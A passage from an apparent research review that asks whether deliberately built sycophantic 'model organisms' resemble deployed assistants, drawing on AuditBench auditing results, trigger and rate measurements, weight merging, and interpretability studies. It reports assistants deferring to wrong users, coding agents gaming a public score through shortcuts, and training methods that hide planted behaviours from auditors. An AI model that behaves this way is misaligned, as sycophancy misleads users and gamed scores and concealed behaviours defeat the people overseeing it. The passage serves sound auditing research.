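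$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{s+\epsilon},$$

where $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores and $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. Because the formula divides by the spread, a slight preference for agreement can matter a good deal when the answers are otherwise about equally good.

After 1,000 steps, models trained with the value-emphasising rubrics agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, and those trained with the opposite rubrics 36.9%, a difference of 2.95 points. The difference grew steadily during training and had the same sign for all 20 values, but it is small compared with the 37.9% that the same model reached with a neutral judge. The researchers chose these values because they were likely to favour sycophancy. Among 20 values picked at random, some increased sycophancy and others reduced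 it. The experiment shows that a kindly worded rubric can make a model more sycophantic, but not how often this happens at AI companies.

The largest effect came from personalisation, which involves no training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models 3,298 messages from invented personas. The messages used pressure tactics to tempt an assistant into agreeing, though independent judges often couldn't identify a message's main tactic. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the persona directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points on average. Agreement rose in all 14 models, and the increases ranged from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini.

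The profile made little difference unless it fit the user. A long conversation about science and mathematics lowered the rate by 1.45 points, while one full of personal material raised it by roughly 2 points, even when the material came from a different persona. Putting a long conversation between the profile and the message weakened the profile's effect. These findings fit OpenAI's observation that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

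The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Invented personas express their preferences more plainly than real people do, so the researchers think they probably overstated the effect. Each model also answered only once, after a fixed script, and the grader can't score questions of advice or taste that have no reference answer.

### Can a flatterer stand in for a model that defers?

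Agreement and praise often occur together, and it would be convenient to study both with one built model. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues tested whether models represent the two internally as the same thing in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025). They used sums and simple facts, and kept only questions that the model answered correctly when nobody suggested an answer. They then varied whether the user's claim was correct and whether the assistant's answer contained praise, which gave them examples of sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and sycophantic praise.

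For each behaviour they took the model's internal activity $h$, a long list of numbers, and subtracted its average over examples without the behaviour ($D^-$) from its average over examples with it ($D^+$):

$$w=\frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_{x\in D^+}h(x)\;-\;\frac{1}{|D^-|}\sum_{x\in D^-}h(x).$$

The resulting direction points from the absence of the behaviour towards its presence. In the model's early layers, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). By layer 25 the similarity had dropped to about 0.07, before the two partly converged again. The praise direction stayed nearly unrelated to both throughout. So the model seems to represent that it is agreeing in its early layers, and whether the user is right only in later ones.

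A model may not use the differences between these directions, so the researchers also added a multiple of each direction to the model's activity as it answered. In Qwen3-30B, adding the direction for sycophantic agreement changed the rate of that behaviour by 16.6 points on average across layers, while the most affected other behaviour changed by only about 1 point. The separation was less clean in Llama 3.1 8B, where the praise direction changed the rate of praise by 38.8 points and that of another behaviour by 7.9. The agreement directions also had separate effects on harder questions about popular misconceptions, though the separation was less clear.

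The evidence on praise is weaker than the evidence on agreement. The researchers inserted phrases such as "You are fantastic" into the answers, and they had no benchmark of naturally occurring flattery to check the result against. A later study by some of the same researchers, *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026), suggests that real flattery is rather different. It found that assistants mostly overpraise what the user has produced, often by calling an ordinary remark insightful, and seldom tell users that they are brilliant.

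That study compares the praise a user gets with the praise a user has earned. Let $V$ be the quality of the user's contribution and $E$ the quality one would expect from such a person, both between 0 and 1. The warranted praise $W$ and the excess $X$ are

$$W=\alpha\,\sigma\big(\beta_0+\beta_1(V-E)\big),\qquad X=\max(0,\,P-W),$$

where $P$ is the praise given, $\sigma$ is the squeezing function from the DPO formula, and the researchers fitted $\alpha$, $\beta_0$ and $\beta_1$ to their own judgements of about 1,000 answers. "Great job" may suit a five-year-old who has solved a simple sum but not an engineer who has done the same. (Two experienced schoolteachers agreed only moderately with the researchers about which praise was excessive, so the line is partly a matter of taste.)

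By this measure, 15.1% of answers from GPT-5.4 and 12.0% from Claude Sonnet 4.6 contained excessive praise. On moral reasoning the rates were 53.9% and 41.9%, but Claude's was only 0.3% on chemistry. A model can therefore rarely overpraise people on questions with checkable answers but often overpraise their views on ethics. GPT-5.4 also adjusted its praise very little to merit. Warranted praise was almost 200 times as high in the most deserving tenth of cases as in the least deserving tenth, but the praise GPT-5.4 gave was only about four times as high.

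Whether a flatterer can stand in for a deferential model depends on the intended use. It can't if researchers want to remove sycophancy by suppressing an internal direction, because suppressing the praise direction may leave deference almost unchanged. It is also a poor substitute for testing audits. Sheshadri and colleagues found that their automated investigator reliably identified the Flattery organisms through ordinary chat, since the flattery appears in ordinary answers. With the same method, it identified the Defer-To-Users organisms in only 17 of 64 runs. With transcripts from Petri, a tool that probes a model over many turns, it succeeded in 41 of 64. A developer who tested an audit only on flatterers would greatly overestimate its chances of detecting deference.

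The forms of sycophancy can be treated as one family because they can share a cause and look alike from outside. OpenAI's update increased both flattery and the validation of anger. People who rated conversations for *The Social Sycophancy Scale* distinguished uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement, but their ratings of all three also reflected a common factor. This is compatible with the findings about internal directions, because training that rewards approval could strengthen several separate habits at once. A model organism with only one of those habits would then be poor evidence of where they came from.

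### Longer conversations and agents

A user can state a mistaken view in the first message, or object after the assistant answers correctly. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work that separates these cases. In that work, the pretrained-only models that the researchers could measure rarely gave up a correct answer under a bare challenge such as "Are you sure?", whereas post-trained models did. A model built to accept whatever the first message asserts may therefore lack the form of sycophancy that post-training seems to add.

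*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested current assistants on this second form. A language model played a user who sent five messages and adapted the pressure to each reply, and a judge then scored the whole conversation. Across 390 scenarios, the share of conversations with a sycophantic failure ranged from 26.2% for Grok 4.6 to 64.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, with GPT-6 Astra at 27.4%. The most common failure was abandoning a well-supported position because the user insisted. About 94% of the failures the judge cited came after the first reply, so a test that stops at one answer would have missed nearly all of them. These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because the researchers built two versions of each scenario and, where they could, kept one on which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had failed. That model was also one of the eight tested, so the selection may have raised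 its rate (42.3%) in particular.

Agents work through a task in many steps, which gives users more chances to pressure the model. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, Jittham (2026) asked six older models whether hotel reviews were genuine. The models changed 4–11% of their verdicts when asked only whether they were sure. When the user asserted the opposite verdict, they changed 15.5–34%, and average accuracy fell by 6.3 points.

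This is weaker evidence than the title suggests. The models used no tools and carried out no task. Some were barely better than chance at spotting fake reviews, and it isn't obviously sycophantic for a model to defer when it is guessing. The figures are also hard to reconcile. On average, models went from right to wrong in 19.4% of cases and from wrong to right in 6.1%, which should have lowered accuracy by about 13 points, not 6.3, unless their first answers happened to be much better in that condition. It is reasonable to believe that pushback makes models less accurate, but not to rely on the reported size of the effect.

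In *Chasing the Public Score*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2026) had thirteen coding agents try to improve machine-learning systems while a user kept asking for a better score on a public test. In 403 of 1,326 runs, the agent raised that score through a shortcut that didn't improve performance on a hidden test. Under heavier pressure, the first shortcut came after about 4 rounds on average, instead of about 20.

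The user wants a system that works, and the agent supplies a pleasing number instead. This is close to telling somebody what they want to hear, though one could also call it reward hacking rather than sycophancy. The effect of pressure supports the sycophancy reading, but an agent pressed for gains may also just run out of honest ones sooner. Either way, a developer can't learn much about this behavior from a model organism that has only learned to agree in conversation.

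### Sycophancy and warmth

A model can also stop being sycophantic in an unhelpful way, by becoming cold. Suppose a user believes the Earth is flat and has just been humiliated by friends for saying so. A good assistant would say that the Earth is round and be kind about the humiliation. Pulipaka and colleagues scored the correction and the kindness separately, because a test that counts all sympathy as sycophancy will reward coldness.

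Instructing the assistants to put accuracy first sharply reduced sycophantic failures in all eight. Gemini 3.8 Flash's rate fell from 64.4% to 7.4%. But the rate at which it failed to respond properly to what users had shared about themselves rose from 5.5% to 41.8%, and GPT-6 Astra's rose from 0.9% to 15.5%. A prompt that asked for both firmness and warmth avoided most of this increase in the four models tested with it, while still cutting sycophancy by roughly half or more. That prompt was tuned by hand against the study's own scoring rules, so it may do less well elsewhere.

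The accuracy instruction reduced several forms of sycophancy together, including giving way under pressure, weighing evidence unfairly and praising too much. This qualifies the findings about separate internal directions, because an instruction may reduce several forms at once even if changing a single direction doesn't. Researchers could therefore reasonably test a new system prompt on a deferential organism first. They would also need to measure warmth, or they might mistake rudeness for a reduction in sycophancy.

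Users don't object to everything that researchers call sycophantic. Raters for *The Social Sycophancy Scale* associated obsequiousness with negative impressions of a chatbot and excitement with positive ones. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) examines Reddit discussions among ChatGPT users. Many found the opening compliments merely irritating and worried more about unconditional agreement. One user reported deliberately proposing bad business ideas and getting support for all of them. Others, especially people dealing with trauma or isolation, wanted and valued affirmation. We can't estimate from these discussions how common any of this is, because the researchers found them by searching for words related to sycophancy.

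### How constructed sycophants compare

AuditBench has an organism somewhere near each of these forms, but some of the matches are loose.

| What deployed assistants do | Nearest AuditBench organism | How the organism differs |
|---|---|---|
| Agree with a mistaken claim | Defer-To-Users | Defers as a rule, even to egregious errors |
| Give way after repeated pushback | Defer-To-Users | Its training conversations have only two turns |
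| Overpraise ideas and work | Flattery | Flatters everyone, on any subject |
| Validate anger or take sides in a quarrel | Emotional Bond | Seeks the user's attachment, which needn't involve agreeing |
| Agree more when they know about the user | Contextual Optimism | Responds to the user's employer, not to the user's views |
| Take shortcuts to please a user who wants results | Hardcode Test Cases | Does so on impossible problems, without any pressure |

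The Flattery organism, which always flatters the user, is closer to deployed assistants than it sounds, because they also praise good and bad work at much the same rate, at least outside technical subjects. The Defer-To-Users organism is less like its counterpart, because if it agrees from the start, it has no position to abandon. The table has no row for the replicated auditing-game model, whose behaviors involve chocolate and bracketed population figures.

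An organism also may not clearly show the behaviour it is described as having. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench organisms before using them, and only 7 passed. To pass, an organism had to show its documented behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to elicit it, and clearly more often than ordinary Qwen 3 14B did. Other prompts might have given a different result, but anyone who borrows an organism should check it on the form of sycophancy they care about.

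Defenders of these models can reply that a model doesn't have to show every form of sycophancy to be useful. The organism in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* confirms users' wrong answers, which is enough to test whether consistency training makes a model confirm more or fewer of them. Making the organism praise users' poetry as well wouldn't improve that experiment. A narrow organism can be preferable, because the researcher knows which behaviour has changed.

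This reply is right as long as the claim covers only the form of sycophancy the organism shows. It fails if researchers present a result about wrong answers to factual questions as a result about sycophancy in general, and a developer then relies on it for an assistant that people consult about their marriages. Vennemeyer and colleagues warn against this generalization in their 2025 study, since progress on one form needn't extend to the others. A researcher who wants to make the broader claim about a remedy could test the remedy on several narrow organisms, one for each form, and report the results separately. Separate organisms wouldn't be enough for a launch review like the one that passed GPT-4o, where reviewers have to judge a single model that has all its habits mixed together and gives mostly good answers.

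## How strong the behaviour should be and how clear its triggers

Deployed assistants are sycophantic only some of the time, whereas researchers who build a model organism usually want it to show the behaviour on most of the prompts meant to elicit it. They also tend to choose a trigger they can state in a few words, such as "the user works at Anthropic". A strong behaviour and a clear trigger save a great deal of work, but both can mislead researchers about deployed assistants.

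### Target and counterfactual rates

Wang and colleagues pair the target rate, measured on prompts that contain the trigger, with a counterfactual rate, measured on the same kind of prompts with the trigger removed. If $Y(x)$ is the set of answers to prompt $x$ that show the behaviour, the two rates for a model $M$ are

$$r=\Pr_{x\sim D_{\text{trigger}}}\big[M(x)\in Y(x)\big],\qquad r_c=\Pr_{x\sim D_{\text{removed}}}\big[M(x)\in Y(x)\big].$$

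A high $r$ alone doesn't show that the trigger matters. Suppose an organism recommends antibiotics for colds on 90% of prompts in which the user claims that they worked last winter, so $r$ is 90%. A researcher then deletes the claim and asks only the question. If the organism recommends antibiotics 5% of the time, the user's claim made the difference. If it still recommends them 88% of the time, it has mostly learned something false about antibiotics and would tell anybody the same thing.

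This happens in practice. The organisms that Wang and colleagues built were not sycophants but medical models with planted biases, one of which was to choose aggressive treatment for young patients. They accepted a model with this bias only if $r$ was at least 60% and $r_c$ at most 30%. In one batch of twelve DPO-trained models, $r$ averaged 62.7% and $r_c$ averaged 33.7%, and only two models met both conditions. Many of the others had presumably learned to favour aggressive treatment for everyone. (The starting model already chose it for 29.6% of the young patients and 22.8% of the others, so neither rate starts from zero.)

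AuditBench tests the strength of a behaviour only in scenarios designed to elicit it, and does not check whether the behaviour disappears when its trigger is removed. Sheshadri and colleagues generated 50 scenarios for each behaviour, had a language model score the answers, and counted the share that scored at least 5 out of 10. This is enough for the Flattery organisms, which are supposed to flatter everyone, but not for Contextual Optimism, because a model that praised everybody's work would do just as well as one that praised only the work of Anthropic's researchers.

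A researcher also has to decide what counts as removing the trigger. Deleting "I work at Anthropic" from a prompt tests whether the employer matters, while changing "Anthropic" to the name of another AI company tests whether the employer has to be Anthropic.

### Why strong behaviour is convenient

Consider an invented detector that catches 90% of sycophantic answers and wrongly flags 5% of the others. If a share $p$ of all answers is sycophantic, the share of the detector's flags that are right is

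$$\frac{0.9p}{0.9p+0.05(1-p)}.$$

For an organism with $p=0.7$ this is $0.63/(0.63+0.015)$, or 97.7%. For an assistant with $p=0.03$ it is $0.027/(0.027+0.0485)$, or 35.8%. When the same detector flags an answer, it is nearly always right for the organism but usually wrong for the assistant, because the assistant gives many more non-sycophantic answers that the detector can flag by mistake.

Real graders have this problem too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues built one that flagged all 131 answers that a majority of human judges called inappropriate agreement, and 24 of the 168 that the majority did not. About 85% of its flags were therefore correct, in a set where 44% of answers were inappropriate. If only 3% of answers were inappropriate and the error rates stayed the same, about 18% of its flags would be correct.

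But error rates vary between models. Without any added profile, the same grader flagged only 0.18% of Claude 4.6 Opus's answers, so it wrongly flagged at most that share. It is easy to recognise that an answer flatly contradicting the user isn't sycophantic, and mistakes are likelier on borderline answers. A blatant organism probably gives few of those, so a grader that does well on it may do worse on an assistant whose sycophancy consists of hedges and omissions.

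Strength also makes changes easier to measure. To detect a fall from rate $p_1$ to rate $p_2$, with an 80% chance of success and a 5% two-sided test, the number of answers a researcher needs from before and from after the change is roughly

$$n=(1.96+0.84)^2\;\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

The squared bracket is about 7.85. For a halving from 70% to 35%,

$$n\approx 7.85\times\frac{0.21+0.2275}{0.35^2}\approx 28,$$

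and for a halving from 6% to 3%,

$$n\approx 7.85\times\frac{0.0564+0.0291}{0.03^2}\approx 745.$$

The formula is an approximation and gives slightly low figures for small groups. These figures also assume no errors in telling sycophantic answers from innocent ones. With the invented detector, a fall from 6% to 3% would look like a fall from 10.1% to about 7.6%, and the researcher would need around 1,940 answers in each group to detect it. Detecting the fall from 70% to 35% would take only about 40 per group.

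Studying how sycophancy works inside a model requires many sycophantic answers. In one condition, *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) tested how often three ordinary chat models abandoned a correct answer when the user objected without giving a reason. Gemma 2 9B did so on 0.8% of roughly 1,500 questions. That left 12 usable examples, too few for the planned analysis, so that condition was left out for Gemma. A deliberately sycophantic model built on Gemma would have supplied hundreds, but they would have been examples of that model's sycophancy rather than Gemma's.

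Researchers can also get more sycophancy without changing the model, by choosing harder prompts. In what Anthropic calls stress-testing, it takes real conversations in which earlier versions of Claude were sycophantic, gives part of each to a new version as if the new version had written the earlier replies, and grades what comes next. Claude tries to stay consistent within a conversation, so the sycophantic replies make it harder for the new version to change course. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationship guidance. The comparison may overstate the improvement if the test conversations were chosen partly because Opus 4.6 had failed in them. Even so, the test measures sycophancy in the assistant that people use.

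### How strong ordinary sycophancy is

A deployed assistant has no single rate of sycophancy for an organism to match. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of personal guidance conversations overall, but in 38% of those about spirituality. When Pulipaka and colleagues applied sustained pressure, five of the eight assistants failed in roughly half of the conversations or more. Bhattacharjee and colleagues sent identical messages to 14 models, and the rates ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%.

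A target rate of 50% is therefore not unnatural in itself, but it needs to be compared with a deployed assistant's rate on the same prompts. If both give way half the time on very hard prompts but only the organism gives way on easy ones, the organism is more sycophantic, and testing only the hard prompts would miss this difference.

Strength can also mean how bad each sycophantic answer is. Pulipaka and colleagues measure this with a deletion test. The judge finds the sentence in the assistant's reply that most favours the user's preferred view and considers what would change if it were deleted. If the recommendation would stay the same, the failure is mild. If the user would come away with a different message, the failure is more serious. It is worst when the favoured claim is the whole point of the reply or returns after pushback. Only about a third of the assistants' failures under ordinary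 conditions were worse than mild.

If the rate in the Defer-To-Users organisms fell to 9% but the content of their answers stayed the same, an auditor would still occasionally find an outrageous answer. An assistant that adds one flattering sentence to otherwise sound advice is much harder to catch.

### Clean triggers and vague ones

In AuditBench, how easily an auditor found a behaviour depended a good deal on what sets it off. The auditor was an AI agent, which questioned each organism and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues counted a run as a success if any guess was right. For some behaviours, an extra tool changed the result considerably:

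| Behaviour | What sets it off | Success with ordinary chat | Success with an extra tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | Nearly any conversation | Reliable | Not needed |
| Animal Welfare | A user who might harm animals | 60 of 64 runs | 37 of 64, with summaries of multi-turn tests |
| Defer-To-Users | A user who is wrong | 17 of 64 runs | 41 of 64, with summaries of multi-turn tests |
| Contextual Optimism | A user who works at Anthropic | Rare | 29 of 32, with user messages written by the organism (only organisms with SFT against confession) |

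Flattery needs no particular prompt, but deference appears only when the user is wrong, so an auditor who asks sensible questions may seldom see it. The multi-turn tests, of up to 15 turns, helped with this, but across all behaviours their summaries lowered the auditor's success rate from 35.5% to 30.9%. This was partly because the auditor spent its time on ideas from the summaries and questioned the organism only about a third as often.

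A simple calculation separates the rarity of a trigger from the strength of a behaviour. If a share $t$ of the auditor's prompts happens to contain the trigger, the chance of seeing the behaviour at least once in $n$ independent prompts is

$$1-(1-t\,r)^n .$$

This example uses $r=0.9$, 20 prompts and invented values of $t$. Flattery has $t$ close to 1, so the auditor sees it almost at once. If one prompt in 20 contains a mistake, the chance of seeing deference is about 60%. If one in 1,000 comes from a supposed employee of Anthropic, the chance of seeing Contextual Optimism is about 2%.

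The formula depends only on the product $t\,r$, so a strong behaviour with a rare trigger can be as hard to find by chance as a weak behaviour with no trigger. But the strong behaviour is easier to confirm once the auditor suspects it. In the Contextual Optimism runs, a tool made the organism write the user's side of a conversation, and it produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The auditor then presented itself as a researcher from various AI companies, and the favouritism was obvious. No comparable statement by the user raises an ordinary assistant's rate of sycophancy to 90%, so an auditor who suspects mild sycophancy has to confirm it by counting, which requires the sample sizes above.

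Without a clear trigger, auditors can also easily mistake one behaviour for another. One AuditBench organism becomes much more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. Summaries of the multi-turn tests described this correctly, but auditors read it as sycophancy and missed the planted behaviour.

Natural triggers are harder to identify clearly, even when they are written deliberately. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write each of their test messages around one of seven pressure tactics, such as flattery, hostility or an appeal to authority. They showed 210 of the messages to two other models that weren't told which tactic each message was supposed to use. Both models detected the assigned tactic in 75.7% of the messages, but both identified it as the dominant one in only 23.3%.

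Some of that shortfall comes from disagreement between the judges, who named the same dominant tactic in only 44.8% of the messages. In about half of those, it was the assigned one. Both judges found flattery and social authority in every message meant to contain them, but found hostility in just 20%. They never agreed that persistence was dominant, perhaps because it is hard to be persistent in a single message. Bhattacharjee and colleagues sensibly treat the labels as a way to get varied messages and do not claim to have isolated seven causes. No people checked the labels, and human judges might see the tactics differently.

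A user who wants a particular answer often flatters, pleads and cites an expert in the same message, so this overlap is realistic. But it makes it hard to say what an organism's trigger should be. An organism trained to give way to appeals to authority may end up responding to flattery if its training messages contain both. The researcher could detect this from the counterfactual rate, but only if they can remove the appeal to authority and leave the flattery in place.

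Pushback is Claude's best-documented natural trigger. If we treat it as an organism's trigger, Anthropic's figures give an $r$ of 18% and an $r_c$ of 9%. This comparison is loose because people who push back may differ in other ways from those who don't. An organism with a clean trigger might have rates of 90% and 5%.

Pushback also explains little of the higher rate of sycophancy in relationship conversations. People pushed back in 21% of these conversations and in 15% of conversations in other domains. If pushback adds 9 points to the sycophancy rate wherever it occurs, a difference of 6 percentage points in pushback should raise the rate for relationships by only about half a point. But the rate was 25% for relationships, against 9% for guidance overall. Something else about relationship conversations must matter much more, and one-sided stories are an obvious candidate. An organism that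 caved only when the user objected would fail to reproduce most of this difference.

Sycophancy also depends on how open the user sounds to disagreement. Across the 14 models Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested, inappropriate agreement averaged 34.2% when the user seemed closed to disagreement, 16.6% when the signals were mixed and 14.0% when the user invited criticism. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's rate instead rose slightly, from 1.5% when the user seemed closed to 4.1% when the user invited criticism. The models in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* differed even more. An objection without reasons changed Llama 3.1 8B's answer on 38.6% of questions, about as often as a stated opinion did, but hardly ever changed Gemma's. Since sycophancy has no single natural trigger to copy, a researcher has to say which assistant the organism is meant to resemble.

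### Turning the strength down

A researcher who has built a strong organism can weaken it by weight merging. A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. Merging averages the weights of the trained organism with those of its starting model:

$$W=(1-q)\,W_{\text{start}}+q\,W_{\text{target}},\qquad 0\le q\le 1.$$

The merged model is the full organism at $q=1$ and the starting model at $q=0$. Many organisms consist of a starting model plus a small trained add-on, and for these, merging means multiplying the add-on by $q$. Merging requires no further training, so a researcher can produce a series of strengths with little compute.

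The behaviour doesn't weaken evenly as an organism is merged back towards its starting model, though. Wang and colleagues did this in steps with one of their age-biased organisms, which had a target rate of 72% before merging. Down to $q=0.8$ the rate was still between 74% and 76%, a difference of one or two answers on a test of 50 prompts, and the counterfactual rate had not changed. The target rate fell below the required 60% only when $q$ was 0.6 or lower. The behaviour also held up well down to 0.6 in the organisms with the other two biases. One plausible explanation is that training had pushed the model well past the point at which it preferred the biased answer, so a somewhat smaller push was still enough to produce that answer. Anyone who wants a particular rate therefore has to measure it at several values of $q$.

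Wang and colleagues used merging to keep a strong behaviour while bringing the rest of the model closer to normal, not to imitate a weak behaviour. Whether a diluted sycophant would resemble a mildly sycophantic assistant is an open question, and there are reasons for doubt. The formula can be rewritten as

$$W=W_{\text{start}}+q\,(W_{\text{target}}-W_{\text{start}}),$$

which shows that merging changes the size of the difference made by training but not its direction. If the full organism defers for an artificial reason, the diluted one probably has a weaker version of the same reason.

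The starting model's own sycophancy also complicates dilution. If a researcher builds an organism on Llama 3.1 8B and dilutes it by lowering $q$, the rate of giving way to bare objections approaches the 38.6% that Llama already shows, rather than zero. When $q$ is low, most of the remaining sycophancy is Llama's own. That may make the model more realistic, but the researcher no longer knows where a given sycophantic answer came from, and knowing the source was the main reason to build an organism.

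Two models can also have the same target rate but behave very differently. One might give way with a probability of 9% on every prompt, while another always gives way on 9% of prompts and never on the rest. A user who gets a bad answer from the first model could often get a better one by asking again, but the second would give the same bad answer every time. Researchers can tell the two apart by sampling several answers to each prompt.

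The same approach would give a fair test of dilution. Researchers could run a diluted organism and a deployed assistant on the same conversations and compare where each is sycophantic. If the organism resembles the assistant, it should also be sycophantic more often when users push back or sound closed to criticism, and more often about relationships than about chemistry. If it is sycophantic mainly on prompts that look like its training data, it is just a weaker artificial case.

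### When a strong case is a fair first test

A researcher who puts severity first can reply that none of this rules out starting with a strong organism. If a detector misses sycophancy in a model that defers nine times out of ten, there is little point in trying it on a model that defers once in ten. Strong organisms are still worth using because they make it easy to discard tools that don't work.

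The reply fails when a researcher treats success on a strong habit as evidence about a weak one. Extra strength may make a habit harder to remove, but it also makes it easier to detect, so an auditor who finds constant flattery may still overlook an assistant that overpraises one essay in eight. For the same reason, researchers who compare model organisms trained in different ways first try to match them on strength.

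Strength is only one of the things that make an organism easy to catch, and AuditBench can't isolate its effect because the behaviours it tests also differ in kind and trigger. A cleaner experiment would keep the form of sycophancy fixed and vary the rest. Researchers could send one conversation in ten to a strong deferential organism and the others to its starting model, so that the auditor saw blatant sycophancy only rarely. They could then try a merged organism with the same overall rate of sycophancy. If auditors caught the first arrangement but missed the second, they would be hindered by subtlety rather than rarity, and a larger sample alone might not help them.

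Remedies need to be tested on organisms with a similar range of sycophancy rates. Suppose a treatment cuts an organism's rate from 90% to 9%. Claude started at about 9% in guidance conversations, and the experiment doesn't show whether the treatment could lower the rate any further.

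## Whether artificial training changes what the model can teach

Two sycophantic models can defer to the same users equally often but have learned to do so in very different ways. One might have learned by imitating thousands of conversations in which an assistant defers, and the other while its developer was training it to be more helpful. This difference probably matters to a researcher who inspects the models' internal activity or wants to know how assistants become sycophantic, though it may not matter to one who only reads their answers.

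### What narrow training leaves behind

Researchers build most organisms by narrow fine-tuning, or further training on texts that all concern one behaviour. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that this training leaves a mark researchers can read even while the model processes unrelated text.

They gave the same 10,000 samples of ordinary web text to an organism and to its starting model. At each of the first five tokens (words or pieces of words) they recorded each model's internal activity $h$ (its activations) at a middle layer and averaged the difference between the two models:

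$$\bar\delta_j=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[h_j^{\text{organism}}(x_i)-h_j^{\text{start}}(x_i)\Big],\qquad N=10{,}000.$$

This average pointed to the subject of the organism's training, even though the texts had nothing to do with that training. When the researchers converted the average into the tokens it most strongly promoted, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 were relevant to the subject, depending on the organism. They also added a multiple of the average to the organism's activations while it answered a question. With this addition, a model trained on false facts about baking was asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, and began to write out a method for making a cake.

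An AI agent with these readings and five messages to send to the models identified the broad subject of training for 91% of 33 organisms, compared with 39% for an agent with 50 messages and no readings. The organisms had 1 to 32 billion parameters and ranged from models with false beliefs to models that played a word-guessing game.

Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. If every training text is about cakes, a model can predict all of them slightly better by leaning towards cakes all the time. To test this, they took the part of the organism's activations that lies along $\bar\delta$ and replaced it with the starting model's:

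$$\tilde h = P\,h^{\text{start}}+(I-P)\,h^{\text{organism}},\qquad P=\frac{\bar\delta\,\bar\delta^{\top}}{\lVert\bar\delta\rVert^2}.$$

This made all three models worse at predicting their fine-tuning texts. It made the Qwen and Llama models better at predicting ordinary text, as expected if the lean helps only with the training data. The Gemma result was unclear because fine-tuning had changed that model so much that replacing activations along almost any direction did some harm.

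Minder and colleagues found few or no traces after ordinary chat training, which covers so many subjects that a model gains little by leaning towards any one of them. They also compared model organisms with the pretrained model from before chat training. Although this difference included everything the model had learned in becoming an assistant, agents could still identify the subject of the narrow training about as well as before. A deployed assistant that became sycophantic during broad training may have no comparable traces.

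The strength of the mark in a constructed sycophant is less certain, since none of the 33 organisms was one. Deference has no subject matter of its own, so conversations in which an assistant defers about medicine, history or tax share only an attitude. The nearest cases in the study were six models trained on bad advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports. Agents given only the readings reliably noticed something wrong in three of them. A sycophant trained on synthetic documents should be easier to read, because every document describes the same fictional model and the same habit.

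### One behaviour, seven ways of training it

Szablewski and colleagues trained model organisms in seven ways and matched how often they showed the target behaviour, so that a stronger behaviour couldn't explain why some were easier to interpret. The three behaviours were harmless: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of bringing up submarines in military discussions.

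One of the seven methods was integrated training. The other six added the behaviour afterwards, by DPO, transcript distillation or synthetic document fine-tuning, each with and without an equal amount of unrelated data. For integrated training, the researchers changed or added about 1.2% of OLMo 2's roughly 378,000 preference pairs for the Italian food model, 1.8% for submarines and 2.4% for cakes. The submarine share was still nearly 7,000 pairs, scattered among the rest of the data. Ordinary DPO, applied afterwards, produced about the same target rate with 368 pairs and a learning rate four times as high.

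The researchers adjusted the length of training and the learning rate until the variants of each behaviour had similar target rates. In the OLMo models, these rates averaged about 28% for cakes, 12% for Italian food and 77% for submarines. The behaviours rarely appeared on unrelated prompts. These figures come from the October 2026 revision of the study, which covers 61 models based on OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 models of about a billion parameters, and another 96 made by distillation. The first version, from July 2026, covered 54 models.

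They then tried four ways of reading the behaviour from the models' internals:

- An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions, in plain English, about another model's activations.
- Steering adds the activation difference to the organism as it writes, much as Minder and colleagues did.
- The logit lens converts activations into the tokens they favour.
- The Jacobian lens does the same with a correction for the different way in which earlier layers represent things.

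In the oracle and steering tests, an AI investigator had to guess the behaviour. The two lenses had an easier test, in which a judge who already knew the behaviour counted relevant tokens. The first version also reported results from sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many features, but the revision leaves these out of the main results because they gave little valid signal.

The training method that produced the most readable organism differed between behaviours, and sometimes between OLMo and Gemma. Submarine models trained on wholly synthetic data were also harder to read than those trained on adapted versions of existing data, although both talked about submarines about equally often. Shuffling the training data made little difference in the cake models, the only ones on which the researchers tested this, so chance in training probably doesn't explain these differences.

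The integrated organisms were more consistently hard to read. They were the hardest or second hardest to read with the oracle and with steering for essentially every behaviour on both starting models. The logit lens gave one exception, for Italian food.

Distillation hid the behaviours even better. The researchers had each organism answer prompts, then trained a clean model from the other family on the answers. These are the average success rates with activation oracles:

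| How the organism acquired the behaviour | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| Directly, average over the trained organisms | 41.1% |
| Integrated training | 10.8% |
| From the answers of a transcript-trained organism | 28.9% |
| From the answers of a document-trained organism | 21.7% |
| From the answers of an organism given DPO afterwards | 6.0% |
| From the answers of an integrated organism | 4.8% |

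All the distilled models learned by imitating transcripts, so imitation alone can't be what makes an organism easy to read. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the original training data are stylistically odd, and that a distilled model avoids this oddness because it learns from answers in its teacher's ordinary style. That would help researchers with small budgets, because distilling from a DPO-trained organism costs far less than rerunning a developer's post-training. The figures in the table are for teachers that were trained to have a behaviour. AuditBench's teacher was instructed to act one out, so we can't use these figures to judge how well AuditBench's method hides a behaviour.

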